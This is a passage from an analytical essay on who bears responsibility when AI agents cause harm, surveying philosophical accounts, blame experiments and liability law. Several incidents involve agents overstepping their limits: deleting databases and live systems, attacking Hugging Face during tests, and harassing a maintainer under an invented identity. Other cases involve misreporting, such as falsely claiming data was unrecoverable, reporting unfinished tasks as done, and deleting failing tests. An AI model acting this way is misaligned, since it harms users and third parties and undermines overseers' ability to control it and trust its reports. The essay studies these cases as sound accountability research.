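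This doesn't settle who was to blame. Management claimed that the engineers had realised they could not meet the EPA's standards without a large investment, had not wanted to bring bad news, and had added the device on their own. If that is true, the engineers intended to break the law and the managers may not have. But the managers intentionally set both goals, and Johnson and Verdicchio think they arguably also created a culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure. In that case, the managers would have to explain why nobody dared to tell them the truth, though the engineers would still have to explain the code.

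### People who act on autopilot

Kropp and Renner objected that people, like Noah at the sink, act automatically too often for intention to separate them neatly from machines. Much of what people do in a company is automatic. An engineer who has copied the same block of code into every engine for years may paste it into the next one without thinking, and a manager may sign forty approvals before lunch. If people were responsible only for what they had in mind at the moment, the objection would mean that neither was responsible. But Johnson and Verdicchio define intentional agency as the capacity for intentional action. The manager who signs without reading still has that capacity, since he could read the forms and would object if one cut his own salary. That is why we can call him negligent, while we would only call a clock that fails to ring broken.

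The objection is stronger for people who have lost the capacity for intentional action, and Noah comes close to that. It also shows a gap in the triad, because Johnson and Verdicchio sort the parties by what they are capable of, not by the conditions they work in. A company could fill the manager's day so that he has no time to read what he signs, and later point to his signature. He would still be capable of intentional action in general, but would have had little chance to use that capacity on any one form.

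### When the program writes the code

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device themselves. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a future in which management replaces the engineers with a software-designing AI and tells it to pass the EPA's test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, but the EPA later finds that the AI's code does the same thing as the 2015 device. Writing code to reach a stated goal is now an ordinary job for a coding agent, though Johnson and Verdicchio called their scenario futuristic.

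In Johnson and Verdicchio's analysis, the AI takes the designer's place and is part of the agency that produced the fraud. But it has only causal agency, so it cannot be malicious or negligent. The inquiry therefore moves back to the earlier triad that produced the AI, in which management was again the user and human software engineers were the designers. Management may have asked for a system that solves problems whether or not the solutions are legal, or the engineers may never have asked whether the law would matter where the system was going to work. Johnson and Verdicchio think we can always go back like this until we reach people, though they concede that it gets harder the further back we go and that we may find only negligence.

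In the database case, responsibility traces back to both the coding agent's developer and the engineer. Volkswagen's management would have both commissioned the AI and set its goal, but the coding agent's developer sells the same program to many customers and had never heard of this company's billing tables. The engineer, in turn, had no say in how the developer trained the program to finish what it starts. Neither has a complete excuse, because the developer could foresee that somebody would give the program too much access, and the engineer could foresee that a program might misuse it. But each can say, with some justification, that the other knew what they did not, and the triad has no rule for dividing responsibility between them.

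Johnson and Verdicchio give two reasons for restricting responsibility to people, and the two don't fit together well. The first is that intentions are not computational, so software can't have any. They state this flatly, but then admit that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the view that a mental state could be a computation. The second reason is practical. Holding people responsible motivates them to behave well, so responsibility should fall on those who can make harm less likely. This reason doesn't depend on whether software has a mind. If penalties made some future program more careful, as fines are supposed to do with companies, it would also support holding the program responsible.

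### The child with the gun

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, mostly avoids the dispute about intentions by asking what a machine can do. The simplest agent on his scale is a robot, borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. An automated car does more, because it follows traffic rules on the way to its destination and somebody can stop it or take over. But it can't understand criticism of its driving and respond by defending or changing how it drives. Nyholm calls this ability responsible agency, which small children don't have yet either.

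He makes another comparison with children. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, they are gardening together, even if she does most of the work. The car is like the child with the rake, because it didn't choose to go to the grocery store or set the speed limit. So it acts, but as a subordinate in a collaboration.

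Nyholm then changes the example from gardening to a bank robbery. The adult comes up with the idea, supervises, and would give orders if necessary, while the child carries the gun and does most of the work. We would hold the adult responsible. So one party to a collaboration can do most of the acting without bearing the blame, as long as another party can bear it.

To find that somebody when a car is driving itself, Nyholm proposes five questions:

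- Who is supervising and controlling it?
- Who can start it, take over or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences does its driving follow?
- Who is best placed to observe what it does on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in outline?

Who is responsible also depends on ownership and people's roles, and two crashes in 2016 show how the answers can differ. In February, a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google, whose engineers monitored and updated its cars, accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks this answer is right if the person in the car really is supervising it and would take over when needed. A company's statement can't make that true of the person at the time.

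### When nobody is watching

For the coding agent, the answers to the five questions involve different people. Nobody supervised it between midnight and morning. The engineer could have stopped it if she had been awake. The agent followed her wishes about the bill and the developer's wishes about finishing the job. Her company had the logs but read them too late, and the developer understood the program best. The manager is involved only through his role, because he approved the run.

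This is normal for agents that run for days. An engineer's promise to step in when needed means little if she learns on Thursday what the program did on Monday. She can still be responsible for what it did, even if there is no collaboration left by then. Suppose the adult in the bank robbery hands over the gun, drops the child at the door and goes home. We would blame him more than if he had stayed to supervise. He is responsible because he started the robbery, and supervising it would only have given him a chance to limit the damage. Nyholm says something similar about equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. If you know that it is dangerous and that you can't predict it, and you use it anyway, you can be responsible for the harm.

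The adult is clearly responsible for the robbery because it was the plan. If the child also sets fire to a car on the way out, the adult is to blame for leaving a child alone with a gun, which is not quite the same as being to blame for arson. The engineer is in a similar position because she asked for a billing repair rather than a deletion. She is responsible for a careless arrangement because she started the run. Whether she is also responsible for the deletion depends on whether she should have expected it.

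Suppose the coding agent hands the duplicate records to a second agent, which clears the tables. The first agent is then the answer to several of Nyholm's questions, because it started the second agent, gave it instructions and could have stopped it. But Nyholm thinks a machine can't be the responsible authority in a collaboration, so we have to look to whoever was in charge of the first agent. This works for any number of layers if each agent takes orders from the one above it and a person is at the top, although that person will know less with each added layer.

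It works less well if the second agent belongs to another company and has its own customers. Nyholm discusses a small version of this problem, a privately owned self-driving car that serves its owner by going to the shops and its maker by driving in the approved way. He finds it very hard to say whether the owner or the maker is more responsible, and doesn't try to settle the question. He also accepts that a real responsibility gap could arise if people lost control of a robot altogether. His account is meant for machines that people can stop or update, which he thinks are the only kind we should put on roads or battlefields.

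*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, applies Nyholm's idea to agents built on language models. It distinguishes four levels of responsibility, again using a bank as the example. A driver who has a seizure and crashes into the bank, which lets someone rob it, is only causally responsible. A child who helps the robber because he thinks it is a game intends what he does. A child who knows that the robbery is for money can also give a reason for helping, and an adult understands that it is wrong as well. Clatterbuck and her colleagues are unsure whether even the next generation of agents will be more than causally responsible, so full accountability has to come from users and developers.

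They add that a developer can change how much each party is responsible for by deciding how much supervision to expect from the user. That seems right when the user can supervise. But if a developer sells a product for unattended work and writes "monitor all runs" into the terms, it shifts blame to the user without giving them any more control.

### Sub-goals that nobody set

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the important difference between people and machines is where their goals come from. She grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency, using Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but not requiring metabolism. Animals get goals such as survival from their biology, whereas an AI system gets its goals from the people who designed it. Any goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals that help achieve the designers' goals.

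When something goes wrong, Popa would ask which human goals the machine was meant to fulfil and which other norms it should not have undermined. Two of her examples come from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper on the responsibility gap. In one, a toy robot learns to run around the apartment and injures a child. The robot was entertaining, as intended, but it broke a norm of safety. In the other, a Mars rover learns its own ways of exploring and falls into a hole. Matthias thought nobody could trace such a fall to the designers, because the rover had learned the behaviour by itself. Popa replies that the designers would most likely claim responsibility for it, and that they should plan for holes next time.

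This approach has a practical advantage. Investigators may never understand each step a learning system took, but they can find out the system's purpose if its makers are open about it. Popa wants regulators to notice when a firm pursues a different goal from the one it states, and to hold the firm to account.

Nobody had set the coding agent's sub-goal of clearing the tables. It served the repair of the bill, as Popa would expect, but it broke the obvious norm that a repair shouldn't destroy the thing being repaired. The deletion was therefore a failure by human standards, but that doesn't make any particular human blameworthy. Designers can have a duty to put things right by planning for holes next time, even if nobody could have foreseen the first fall. Popa agrees with Matthias that we shouldn't blame people for what they did not fully control. So her account is more useful for identifying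 who must fix the program than for identifying anyone who did wrong.

Some sub-goals don't serve the goal they came from. A developer who rewards finished tasks may get a program that reports unfinished tasks as finished, or that deletes the tests it can't pass. Neither the customer nor the developer wants this. This behavior is unlike falling into a hole, because the program may be quite good at it, though Popa could still call it a malfunction. Human goals explain why the developer trained the program that way but not what it learned.

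Even a clear goal does not fully determine how to act on it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as dinner at restaurant B. Both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting into A and are certain of getting into B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B. They have the same preferences and beliefs, and differ only in their attitude to risk.

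A coding agent also has to have an attitude to risk. Told to "repair the bill", it could clear and rebuild the tables, which might fix everything at once, or correct the records one by one, which is slow but safe. The instruction doesn't determine which to choose. If neither the engineer nor the developer decided how bold the program should be, its boldness was a by-product of training, and the question of whose goal it served has no answer. It would be more useful to ask who should have decided. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have moral duties here, to users and to society.

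Popa also has to explain why having someone else's goals should matter for responsibility. The engineer got her goal from her employer, but she is still responsible for handing over the password. Something else seems to relieve the program of responsibility, such as its inability to understand and respond to criticism, which Nyholm points out.

### Is "agent" the wrong word?

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, prefer not to call machines agents at all. They criticize, among others, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who argued in 2004 that a program can be a moral agent without being responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders hold that the right definition of an agent depends on what we want to observe. If we ignore intentions, they say, any system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptive is an agent, and it is a moral agent if its actions have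 morally good or bad consequences.

Fritz and colleagues apply Floridi and Sanders's account to a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The program responded to the résumés, sorted them without help and learned from data, so it would count as a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders would not hold it responsible, because responsibility requires intention. They would call it accountable, meaning that people may modify, disconnect or delete it.

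This makes some sense. Learning systems can do harm that no designer foresaw, and Floridi thinks conventional ethics puts too much of the burden on humans. People should also be able to switch off a harmful program before anyone has decided who was at fault. Amazon eventually shut its program down after failing to remove the discrimination completely.

Fritz and colleagues reply that Amazon could do so without calling the program a moral agent. Avalanches and rabid dogs also cause suffering, and nobody calls them moral agents. The avalanche is a poor comparison because it doesn't adapt, but the dog arguably meets all three conditions. The word "accountable" is also misleading, because an accountable person can usually give an account of what they did, and deleting a program doesn't produce one. Fritz and colleagues worry that the people who are responsible will be excused too early. Popa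 makes a related complaint, which goes back to Johnson, that Floridi and Sanders take such an abstract view that they overlook the designers.

They are kinder to Johnson and call her account almost accurate. But they object that she uses "agency" for people, for computers and for the two together, which blurs the distinctions we need for assigning responsibility. They would call the computer's part a "factor", a "cause" or an "actor". "Actor" would hardly be clearer, given how Latour uses it. "Cause" is clear, but it puts the coding agent in the same class as the password, although only the coding agent generated a plan. Popa thinks a minimal notion of agency helps to separate AI systems from simple tools. We can see what a hammer is for from its shape, but a learning system's workings are too long and obscure to show us its purpose, so we need its goals to explain what it does.

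Johnson and Verdicchio could meet most of the objection by always writing "causal agent" instead of "agent", since calling a program a causal agent excuses nobody. Fritz and colleagues could fairly answer that headline writers will drop the word "causal".

Johnson and Verdicchio's triad is also rather coarse, because its only roles for people are user and designer. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when a learning system harms someone, including the managers who chose it, the software engineers, and the people who provided the training data, often unknowingly. Someone whose old job application ended up in the training data is neither a user nor a designer.

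### Machines without owners

So far there has always been a person to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then causes harm. The paper argues that in such cases it may be useful to sanction the system itself. On this view, personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers for its own purposes and can grant separately, so an AI system could have a duty to pay damages without having a right to vote.

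Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their precedent. The owner of a ship that does enormous damage may be hidden behind shell companies abroad, so the law lets claimants sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship, and can sell it if the owner doesn't appear and satisfy the claim. They suggest that an AI system might likewise need a registered title, and capital or insurance to cover damages, before it may do business. A court could then revoke the title and take the money. They compare this to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave could trade with and that capped the owner's liability.

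Leibo and colleagues think the simpler approach of requiring a human owner or guardian for every system would fail when the owner has died or somebody has hidden who is in control, and they expect both to be common. Even an owner who can be found may argue that he neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did.

The comparison with ships also weakens their case. Arresting a ship is effective because the ship is valuable, can't be in two harbours at once, and usually has an owner who wants it back, so the arrest is largely a way of reaching a person. An ownerless program has nobody behind it to reach, and claimants get only the assets it holds. A program can also copy itself and acquire new credentials. To address this, Leibo and colleagues propose, among other remedies, recording which system created which, so that new systems inherit their creators' reputations.

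If systems without a traceable owner can bear duties of their own, a company with a risky product also has one more reason to be untraceable. A large enough deposit would weaken this incentive, as would pressure on the firms that supply the underlying models. Leibo and colleagues describe these firms as few and identifiable, and they could refuse to serve unregistered agents. But if those firms can be found, there is still someone to hold responsible. Finding someone is harder when a program runs on a model that its late owner had downloaded, though even then somebody is renting it a computer.

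A program with such duties would be liable, since it would have to pay, but its victims still couldn't get a justification from it. Leibo and colleagues would not put it this way, because they think communities confer both moral and legal personhood. Johnson and Verdicchio's practical reason would support their view if the risk of losing its money reliably made a program more careful. Holding the program responsible wouldn't excuse the person who set it running and made no arrangements for what came next. That person could still have been negligent, even if he is now dead and unable to pay, which is a good argument for a compensation fund.

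The deleted database has a traceable owner and a traceable developer, and for such a case the accounts differ less about who must answer than about what to call the program:

| Account | What makes the machine an agent | Who answers for the deleted database | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Verdicchio | It has effects, as part of a triad with a user and a designer | The engineer and manager as users, the developer as designer | A maker and a user who each lacked what the other knew |
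| Nyholm | It pursues goals within rules, under somebody's authority | Those who started the run and could have stopped it, and perhaps the developer | Agents that serve several companies at once |
| Popa | It pursues goals that people built into it | The developer, and those who approved the program's use | A learned tendency that serves nobody's goal |
| Floridi and Sanders | It is interactive, autonomous and adaptive | The program is "accountable", so people may change or delete it; only humans can be responsible | A rabid dog |
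| Fritz and colleagues | Nothing; it is a cause or factor | The people who built, chose and used the program | Telling a program that plans from a password |
| Leibo and colleagues | A community gives it duties because that is useful | The company or the developer, since both can be found | A program that copies itself to escape a penalty |

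## Whom do people, companies and courts blame when a machine does harm?

Customers, reporters, employers and juries decide who is actually held responsible for a machine, whatever philosophers say about who should be. Hornborg and others fear that these people will blame the humans less when they hear that a machine acted. Psychologists have been testing this for several years, and the fear seems justified in some situations but not in others.

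### A tool or an artist

In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, after estimating it at $10,000. Christie's had told the public that an algorithm, not a human mind, created it. But a Parisian art collective, Obvious, had selected, printed and marketed the picture. Obvious received all the money, although it had apparently used code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

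Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment on the sale of an AI-generated artwork. About 320 people read about an AI-generated picture that had either sold at a prestigious auction house or infringed copyright. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read that the AI was itself an artist. All participants then rated how responsible everyone involved was, and divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans.

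People who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, as the critics would expect, but they also held the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm more responsible. The published statistics imply shifts of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and somewhat larger shifts for the money. The human artist was the most accountable person in both versions. Describing the AI as an agent therefore moved some responsibility from one human to another, and someone in Barrat's position might have gained from it.

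However, the two stories differed in the behaviour they described as well as in their wording. The tool did what a person made it do, while the agent took actions of its own. If the artist did less of the work in the second story, giving her less credit is accurate. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the behaviour.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, described the same events in two different ways. Their 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose home cure for the common cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. In a statistical model that took account of the students' experience with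 AI, the first wording lowered the responsibility they assigned to the company, and students with little experience of AI held the program more responsible. This is what the critics fear, but the result is fragile, because the company's average responsibility rating, on a scale up to 100, was slightly higher with the first wording (72) than with the second (69).

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the wording of texts about AI had little or no effect on how people ranked responsibility for harm. Most of the 815 American participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. The texts described either recommendation systems as strongly influencing what people buy or companies as using the systems to do so. Before and after reading, participants ranked the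 user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a customer's wasted trip after a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours. The wording also had little or no effect on other opinions about AI. A separate group did change their views after reading warnings about catastrophic risks, so one reading session was enough to change opinions.

Hou and colleagues can't rule out that years of headlines have an effect that one session doesn't, and their texts described AI in general rather than a particular accident. Still, their result makes it less likely that a sentence such as "the agent deleted the tables" is enough to make readers overlook the engineer.

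### Who chose to rob the bank?

Blame shifts much more when the machine does something different. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people that an AI had stolen money by hacking bank accounts, and varied how much of this its user had asked for. Participants rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100:

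| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Money, by whatever means the AI chose | 50 | 74 |
| Neither; the AI wanted money to gain influence | 49 | 73 |

The last two rows are nearly identical, although an AI that seeks power by itself is surely more alarming than one that goes too far in carrying out a task it was given. People seem to have considered who chose the hacking rather than who chose the ultimate goal.

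It is reasonable to blame the user less in these cases, because someone who asks for money has done less wrong than someone who asks for a robbery. But it would be a problem if nobody who could answer for the harm were blamed, so Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants judged that the developer and the AI caused the theft to about the same degree. Blame for the AI hardly changed from the earlier story, but blame for the user fell, even though the user in the new story left the system unsupervised. Participants did not have to blame one party less in order to blame another more.

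In a further study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user again asked only for money, but his average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story mentioned a single AI system. This is an example of the pie fallacy. It is better evidence for the critics' fear than any of the results about wording, because listing more parts seems to have been enough to make a person look less guilty. But the two groups came from separate studies, with average ages of 45 and 38, so some of the difference may have other causes.

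People also judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same act. When the AI asked for money and the human chose to hack the banks, the human received a blame score of 94, twenty points more than the AI received when it made that choice. Using an AI may also increase the blame a person receives. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment about users who produce harmful content, conducted with 1,802 people and repeated in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. British participants blamed users who had used a language model more than those who had worked without one.

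### The nearest human

Some people get more blame than they deserve because a machine was involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of these accidents dwelt on the mistakes of operators and pilots who were struggling with confusing equipment. Epstein and colleagues give the everyday example of a customer who shouts at an airline's desk employee about a cancelled flight.

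The best-known experimental support comes from Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They asked 786 people about a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first, either of which could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver is on a safe course when the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In another story, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene, so both make a mistake. Participants rated the human's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's.

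This seems to happen because a human's presence makes people more lenient towards the machine. A machine that was the main driver scored 68 when its monitor was another machine and 57 when its monitor was a person. "The machine" here includes the company that made the car, since Awad and colleagues asked some participants about the car and others about the company. The direction of the gap between human and machine is better established than its size. A second study, with 382 people, found about the same gap, but in later studies with different designs it was usually smaller, and in the largest of them, with 2,000 people, it was less than 3 points.

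A crash in March 2018 followed a similar pattern. An Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom neither the car nor its back-up driver had detected in time. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, and the press focused on the driver's distraction. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

These findings support only part of Elish's idea. In the stories that Awad and colleagues used, the human could have swerved and didn't, and people blamed her more than the car for the same mistake. That doesn't show that people would blame her for something she could not help. The user in the bank story had even less control over the theft than these drivers had over their cars, and participants blamed him less than the AI. A person may become a crumple zone only when there is a visible lapse, such as a missed pedestrian or a password with too much access. Owning the machine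 could matter too. In the experiments on property in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed the property more than its owner.

### When the machine can't pay

A juror who blames an AI system can't make it pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm from generative AI. Each juror read two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offers it to the public). Thirty-six per cent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case.

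One case involved a loss of business data, much like the subscription company's. A juror gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately. Across the whole group, people who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they use were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case, so the answer doesn't show that this juror was naive about machines.

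The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One juror had first assigned 10 per cent to the author of a leaked manuscript, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The same juror now assigned 25 per cent to the author, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. The deployer's share fell even though the deployer had put the AI into service. If the author had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the damages by the author's share of the fault, as most American states do in some form, the author would have received $75,000 instead of $90,000.

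Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Jurors had given fault to the AI in 97 of the sets of answers analysed. In 71 of these, some of that fault moved to the victim, the user or both when the AI was taken off the list. But a juror who scales up everyone's share in proportion to fill the gap also raises the victim's. Without counting such changes, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 cases, or 27 per cent. Even this may be too high, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

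People who aren't acting as jurors can be more suspicious of companies. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbots, found that some participants saw companies' warnings about possible errors as an attempt to deflect blame. But when the problem was a chatbot's hidden reasoning, 13 people blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.

### "User error" and "autonomous behaviour"

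Companies that explain an accident have a reputation to protect. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Kiro instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, which affected customers in mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives this account, relying on an incident database and a blog.

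Amazon blamed a person, although the critics of machine agency expected companies to blame the machine. Blaming a person protected Kiro, Amazon's own product. Customers who lost service could complain to Amazon either way, since both the tool and the permissions were Amazon's. But potential buyers of Kiro would presumably worry more about a design failure than about a careless engineer.

Medsker and Virmani regard the engineer as a moral crumple zone and go too far when they say that no human could have prevented the failure. Perhaps nobody could have stopped the deletion once it had started, but someone could have restricted the permissions beforehand. Amazon also required two people to approve such changes but had not extended that rule to the agent. So Amazon's explanation was correct, but like "they let it" in the database case, it leaves out why a program told to fix a defect deleted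 a working system.

They also warn more generally about the phrase "autonomous behaviour", which they call a terminal explanation because it seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible, so people may stop asking. They recommend that an incident report that uses the phrase also list the human decisions that gave the system its permissions. This is good advice, and it would have been useful to the subscription company the morning after the deletion.

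But they also claim that what looks like a machine's decision always results from objectives and limits that people chose. People chose Kiro's task and permissions, but there is no sign that anyone chose a tendency to repair things by deleting them, which may have been a by-product of training. An inquiry can therefore stop too early by settling on "user error" as well as on "autonomous behaviour". In the Kiro case, settling on "user error" meant not asking whether training had produced such a tendency.

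The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had a similar experience in 2025 while testing Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to touch the live data. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he later did so by hand. Medsker and Virmani say that the agent lied, though their evidence shows only that its statement was false. They are right that investigators should work from logs recorded at the time, not from the system's later statements. Replit's chief executive announced changes to the product, including separating test data from live data. He treated the deletion as something for the company to fix, whatever Lemkin or the agent had done.

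In 2026, the developers' own tests harmed outsiders. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). The company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation*, August 2026).

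METR explained the attack by the agents' goals, going further than most critics of machine agency would allow. This explanation didn't excuse OpenAI. If a test's scoring gives agents a reason to attack a third party, the test's designers have something specific to change. They could not have learned this from the label "autonomous behaviour".

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) describes the tests as misconfigured, which implies that the people who set them up were at least part of the cause. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training.

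Neither company seems to have used its agents' autonomy as an excuse. That excuse would have been hard to make, because a developer that tests its own agents is also their user and has no customer to blame. We can't conclude that the same firms would be as forthcoming if one of their agents deleted a customer's database.

Sometimes people can find no one to answer for the harm. After the maintainer of an open-source project rejected a contribution from an agent running on the free software OpenClaw, the agent attacked him. It used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case as an example of what it calls constitutive unaccountability, in which no effort can make anyone answerable unless the arrangement changes. People can change the arrangement, for example by requiring every agent on a website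 to have a registered operator. The maintainer would then have had someone to complain to.

### What a defendant may argue

In 2024, Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the airline was not responsible for it. The chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline had refused to honour it. The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that a company is liable for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.

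The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts, and the case was an easy one. Medsker and Virmani point out that it involved one victim, a definite loss and a simple chain of causes. Once the tribunal had rejected the idea that the chatbot was independent, only the airline could plausibly have been at fault.

A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, has ruled out a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault. If the subscription company were in California, neither it nor the coding agent's developer could tell a court that the agent had acted on its own. The developer could still point to the password and the company to the training, and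 the statute doesn't settle which of them is at fault.

A jury would then have to divide the fault, and blame leakage could occur at this step. A 2026 Colorado law directs courts to divide fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect the full award from a company even if jurors had put most of the fault on a user who couldn't pay. This would help when blame leaks to the user. It would help much less when blame leaks to the victim, because courts generally subtract the victim's share of the fault from the award before anyone pays.

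In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. It has since withdrawn the proposal, which Medsker and Virmani take as a sign of retreat. They don't mention the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. So a manufacturer gains little by saying that it did everything right and the machine acted by itself. Nguyen and colleagues note that no American state has a comparable rule for AI products.

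The directive would not help the subscription company. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers lost data only if the data were not used for professional purposes. Someone whose AI assistant deleted the family photographs might have a claim, but a company that lost its customer list would have to rely on its contract with the developer, which the developer probably wrote.

American courts already have another way to keep people responsible without denying that somebody else acted. When an employee does harm at work, the employer is usually liable for the employee's whole share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, which took the employer past the 60 per cent at which the state can make one defendant pay all the damages. The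 employee had acted with intentions of her own, but that didn't reduce what the employer owed.

If courts treated AI systems in the same way, a juror could assign 65 per cent of the fault to a program, and its employer would have to pay for that share. In the database case, a court would first have to decide whether the coding agent was working that night for the subscription company or its developer.

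## How much control over a machine does responsibility require?

A court can make a company pay for what a program did even if nobody there could have prevented it. Blame usually requires control and foresight, and nobody was controlling the coding agent after midnight. Andreas Matthias turned this difficulty into a general argument in his 2004 paper on learning machines, which gave the responsibility gap its name:

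1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. Some learning machines do things that nobody can control or foresee to that degree.
3. The machines can't be responsible themselves.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

A conventional program does what its programmers wrote, including their mistakes, but a learning machine's behaviour also depends on the data it receives, sometimes after it has left its maker. The maker may be unable to say what rule the machine now follows. In Matthias's words, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

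The conclusion is worrying only if somebody ought to be responsible. Nobody is to blame for an earthquake, and we don't feel that a culprit is missing the way we do when a program deletes a customer list.

Critics have disputed every step of the argument. Those who would penalise ownerless programs reject the third premise, or at least want to act as if it were false. The other replies concern what people control, what they can foresee and whether the conclusion is as bad as it sounds.

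### Who pressed the button?

One reply to Matthias is that control over the decision to use a machine is enough for responsibility. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory where the only human task is to press a button at the start of each cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute out of other parts instead of stopping. The resulting car works but differs from the design.

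Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold whoever pressed the button entirely responsible for this car. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they were running a program that could not have started by itself. He then considers the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could have left the weapon off, and he could foresee that a weapon acting on its own might make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that the commander is open to blame, since his control over the weapon now consists only of activating it.

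Sparrow compared blaming the programmers of an autonomous machine to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Calderonio answers that an AI system never becomes independent as a grown child does, because it needs outside input every time it runs.

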